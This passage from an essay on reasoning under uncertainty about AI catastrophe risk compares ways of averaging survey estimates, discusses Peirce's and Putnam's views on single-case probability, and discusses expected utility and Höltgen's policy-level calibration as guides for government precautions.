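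Stability may also explain why some probabilities seem more objective than others. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability depends on a method that selects some facts about a situation and ignores the rest. Casino odds seem objective because hardly anything a gambler could learn would change them. But they are not perfectly stable. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that improved their predictions at roulette and used it successfully in casinos.

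### Turning a spread of risks into one number

An unstable credence is often an average of several possible levels of risk, and the choice of average can matter a lot. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, applies a method that three researchers, including Toby Ord, had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. It uses a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk gave probabilities for the steps of an argument much like Carlsmith's. When asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if human-level AI is invented, they gave an average of 23.2 percent.

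The method combines their answers to the separate steps.

1. For each step, pick one person's answer at random.
2. Multiply the chosen answers to get one possible level of risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at the spread of results.

About half the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. One low answer is enough to make a result low. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and even a further step at 100 percent would not raise it. The essay summarises the results with their geometric mean, 1.6 percent, while their arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 9.65 percent.

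A smaller example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose our world is equally likely to be any of 1,000 worlds with these levels of risk.

| Risk of catastrophe (invented example) | Worlds | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 |
| All worlds | 1,000 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean is 10 percent, the share of worlds that should suffer a catastrophe. To find the geometric mean that the essay uses, we convert each risk to odds, so that 1 percent becomes 1/99, and multiply them:

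(1/99)^0.5 × (1/9)^0.4 × (11/9)^0.1 = 0.043

Odds of 0.043 correspond to a probability of about 4.1 percent. This average is very sensitive to the lowest risks. If the risk in the 500 safest worlds were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 9.5 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.4 percent.

The arithmetic mean is the right credence for a person who doesn't know which world they are in. If they bet at odds that imply 4.1 percent, they should expect to lose money, because catastrophes happen in 10 percent of the worlds. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining different people's estimates of the same thing, and some forecasting researchers prefer it for this. The survey answers are people's opinions, but the essay treats the results as possible worlds when it concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3 percent.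 If the results are possible worlds, they support a credence of 9.65 percent.

The method also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose an argument has two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. If the steps are unrelated, the four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, which average 25 percent. If the two probabilities are always high or low together, the products are 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. The essay acknowledges that such connections are a serious weakness.

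Its main advice is to pay more attention to the spread than to any average, since a government might want very different precautions in a low-risk world and a high-risk one. That is reasonable, but many different spreads have the same average. A 10 percent risk could be an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent and a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent. These descriptions help a government only if they correspond to facts it could discover or change, such as how hard alignment is or which companies can build advanced AI.

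### Peirce's two packs of cards

Even a single, stable and correct probability may seem a strange guide to a choice we make only once. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised this problem in his 1878 essay *The Doctrine of Chances*. He held that a probability is the share of inferences of a certain kind that lead to the truth. A single inference either leads to the truth or doesn't, so he thought that probability has no meaning in a single case considered by itself.

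He then imagined a person who must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and one black, the other with 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal woe. The person should clearly choose the mostly red pack, but they will never draw again, so they can't benefit from its better odds over many draws. If they draw its one black card, it is no consolation that most such draws would have been red.

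Peirce noticed that an ordinary life has the same problem to a lesser degree. Each of us takes a limited number of risks, so we can't be certain our luck will even out. Even an insurance company will have a run of losses that ruins it if it lasts long enough.

Peirce's solution was that a logical person cannot care only about their own fate. They must identify with a community that has no limit in space or time, whose members together face endlessly many such choices. The community does better if its members choose the mostly red pack. "Logic is rooted in the social principle", he wrote. He required people only to recognise that heroic unselfishness is possible and to judge their own inferences by it, not to achieve it themselves.

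A government that accepted this answer would treat its decision about AI as one of the many decisions people make at similar odds. Precautions against a 10 percent risk could be justified by their results across all those decisions, even if the AI catastrophe would never have happened. But an AI catastrophe could destroy the community on which the answer depends. Peirce conceded that we have no reason to think humanity will last forever, and said it is enough to hope that it will. His community also included any other intelligent beings we could ever be in contact with, so human extinction would not necessarily end it.

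In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Hilary Putnam found Peirce's solution to the puzzle unconvincing. People who face the two packs want to save themselves. They would choose the mostly red one even if they didn't care how strangers fare in the long run, and they would be right to. Putnam concluded that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from the long run or from anyone's welfare. In *Peirce's puzzle and Putnam's progress*, Sleeper (1994) says the underlying question is why I should be reasonable.

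Putnam's objection is persuasive, although his own answer leaves the obligation unexplained. On his view, a government need not show that acting on a 10 percent estimate gives better results over many cases. If 10 percent is the reasonable credence, the government already has a reason to take the risk more seriously than a 1 percent risk. His view does not help it decide whether 10 percent is reasonable, or how much to sacrifice to reduce the risk.

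### The answer from expected utility

Decision theorists usually say that a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If happiness has a value of 1 and woe a value of 0, the mostly red pack has an expected utility of 25/26 and the other 1/26. The calculation is the same whether the person draws once or a million times.

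Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. This is a good reply to people who think probabilities are useless without repetition. Peirce, though, wanted to know why a greater chance of happiness is worth having when there is only one draw. It is less clear that Savage's proof answers him, because its conditions already imply that a person who prefers happiness to woe should prefer a greater chance of it.

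Under the expected-utility answer, the size of the estimate matters to a government. Suppose some measures would halve the risk of AI catastrophe. If the risk is 10 percent, they lower it by 5 percentage points, so they are worth taking in expectation if the catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as the measures. The catastrophe would have to be more than 200 times as bad if the risk is 1 percent, and more than five times as bad if it is 40 percent.

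A government that thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the measures would therefore make the same decision at any probability between 1 and 40 percent, but one that thinks it would be 50 times as bad would have to decide which part of the range to believe. Some officials may be unable to make the comparison. Savage's conditions require people to rank all their options, but it is hard to say how many times worse human extinction is than a long delay in medical progress. The calculation also does not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection to restricting people on the basis of disputed estimates.

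### Judging policies instead of single acts

Höltgen proposes judging a policy for making many decisions instead of judging each decision alone. His example is a person who loses 1 point of value by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 3 points by going without one in the rain. They maximise expected utility by carrying the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent.

Suppose the forecast is 40 percent on 100 days, and it rains on 40 of them. Someone who always carries an umbrella loses 60 points, and someone who never carries one loses 120. The expected losses equal the actual ones because the forecasts are calibrated. Höltgen proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of outcomes that matter equally to a person, the person's total expected utility equals the total they actually receive. Carrying an umbrella on a day that turns out dry can therefore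 be a good decision, because it follows from a policy that works well over many days.

A government could likewise adopt one policy for all 10 percent risks of disaster, including epidemics, dam failures and AI catastrophe. It could then defend precautions against AI by pointing to the policy's results for other risks. But this defense requires the outcomes to matter equally, and a dam failure is not nearly as bad as human extinction. No number of successful decisions about dams would make up for a wrong one about AI. AI catastrophe may be in a group of its own, in which case only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent could be perfectly calibrated.

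Höltgen admits that the proposal is harder to apply to a few very serious decisions, such as a patient's choice of treatment for breast cancer. One of his two suggestions for such cases is that a method's good record on many earlier forecasts still gives some reason to trust it on the next. For AI, this again depends on whether the earlier forecasts were similar enough.

The other suggestion is that people may reasonably be more cautious when they can't expect good and bad luck to balance out. They could use a range and choose the policy with the best result under its least favourable figure. A government with a range of 1 to 40 percent would then plan as if the risk were 40 percent. If it worried equally about the harm from delaying AI, such as deaths in a pandemic that AI could have helped stop, it would have to use the least favourable figure for that harm too, and it could not decide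 which danger to accept by caution alone.
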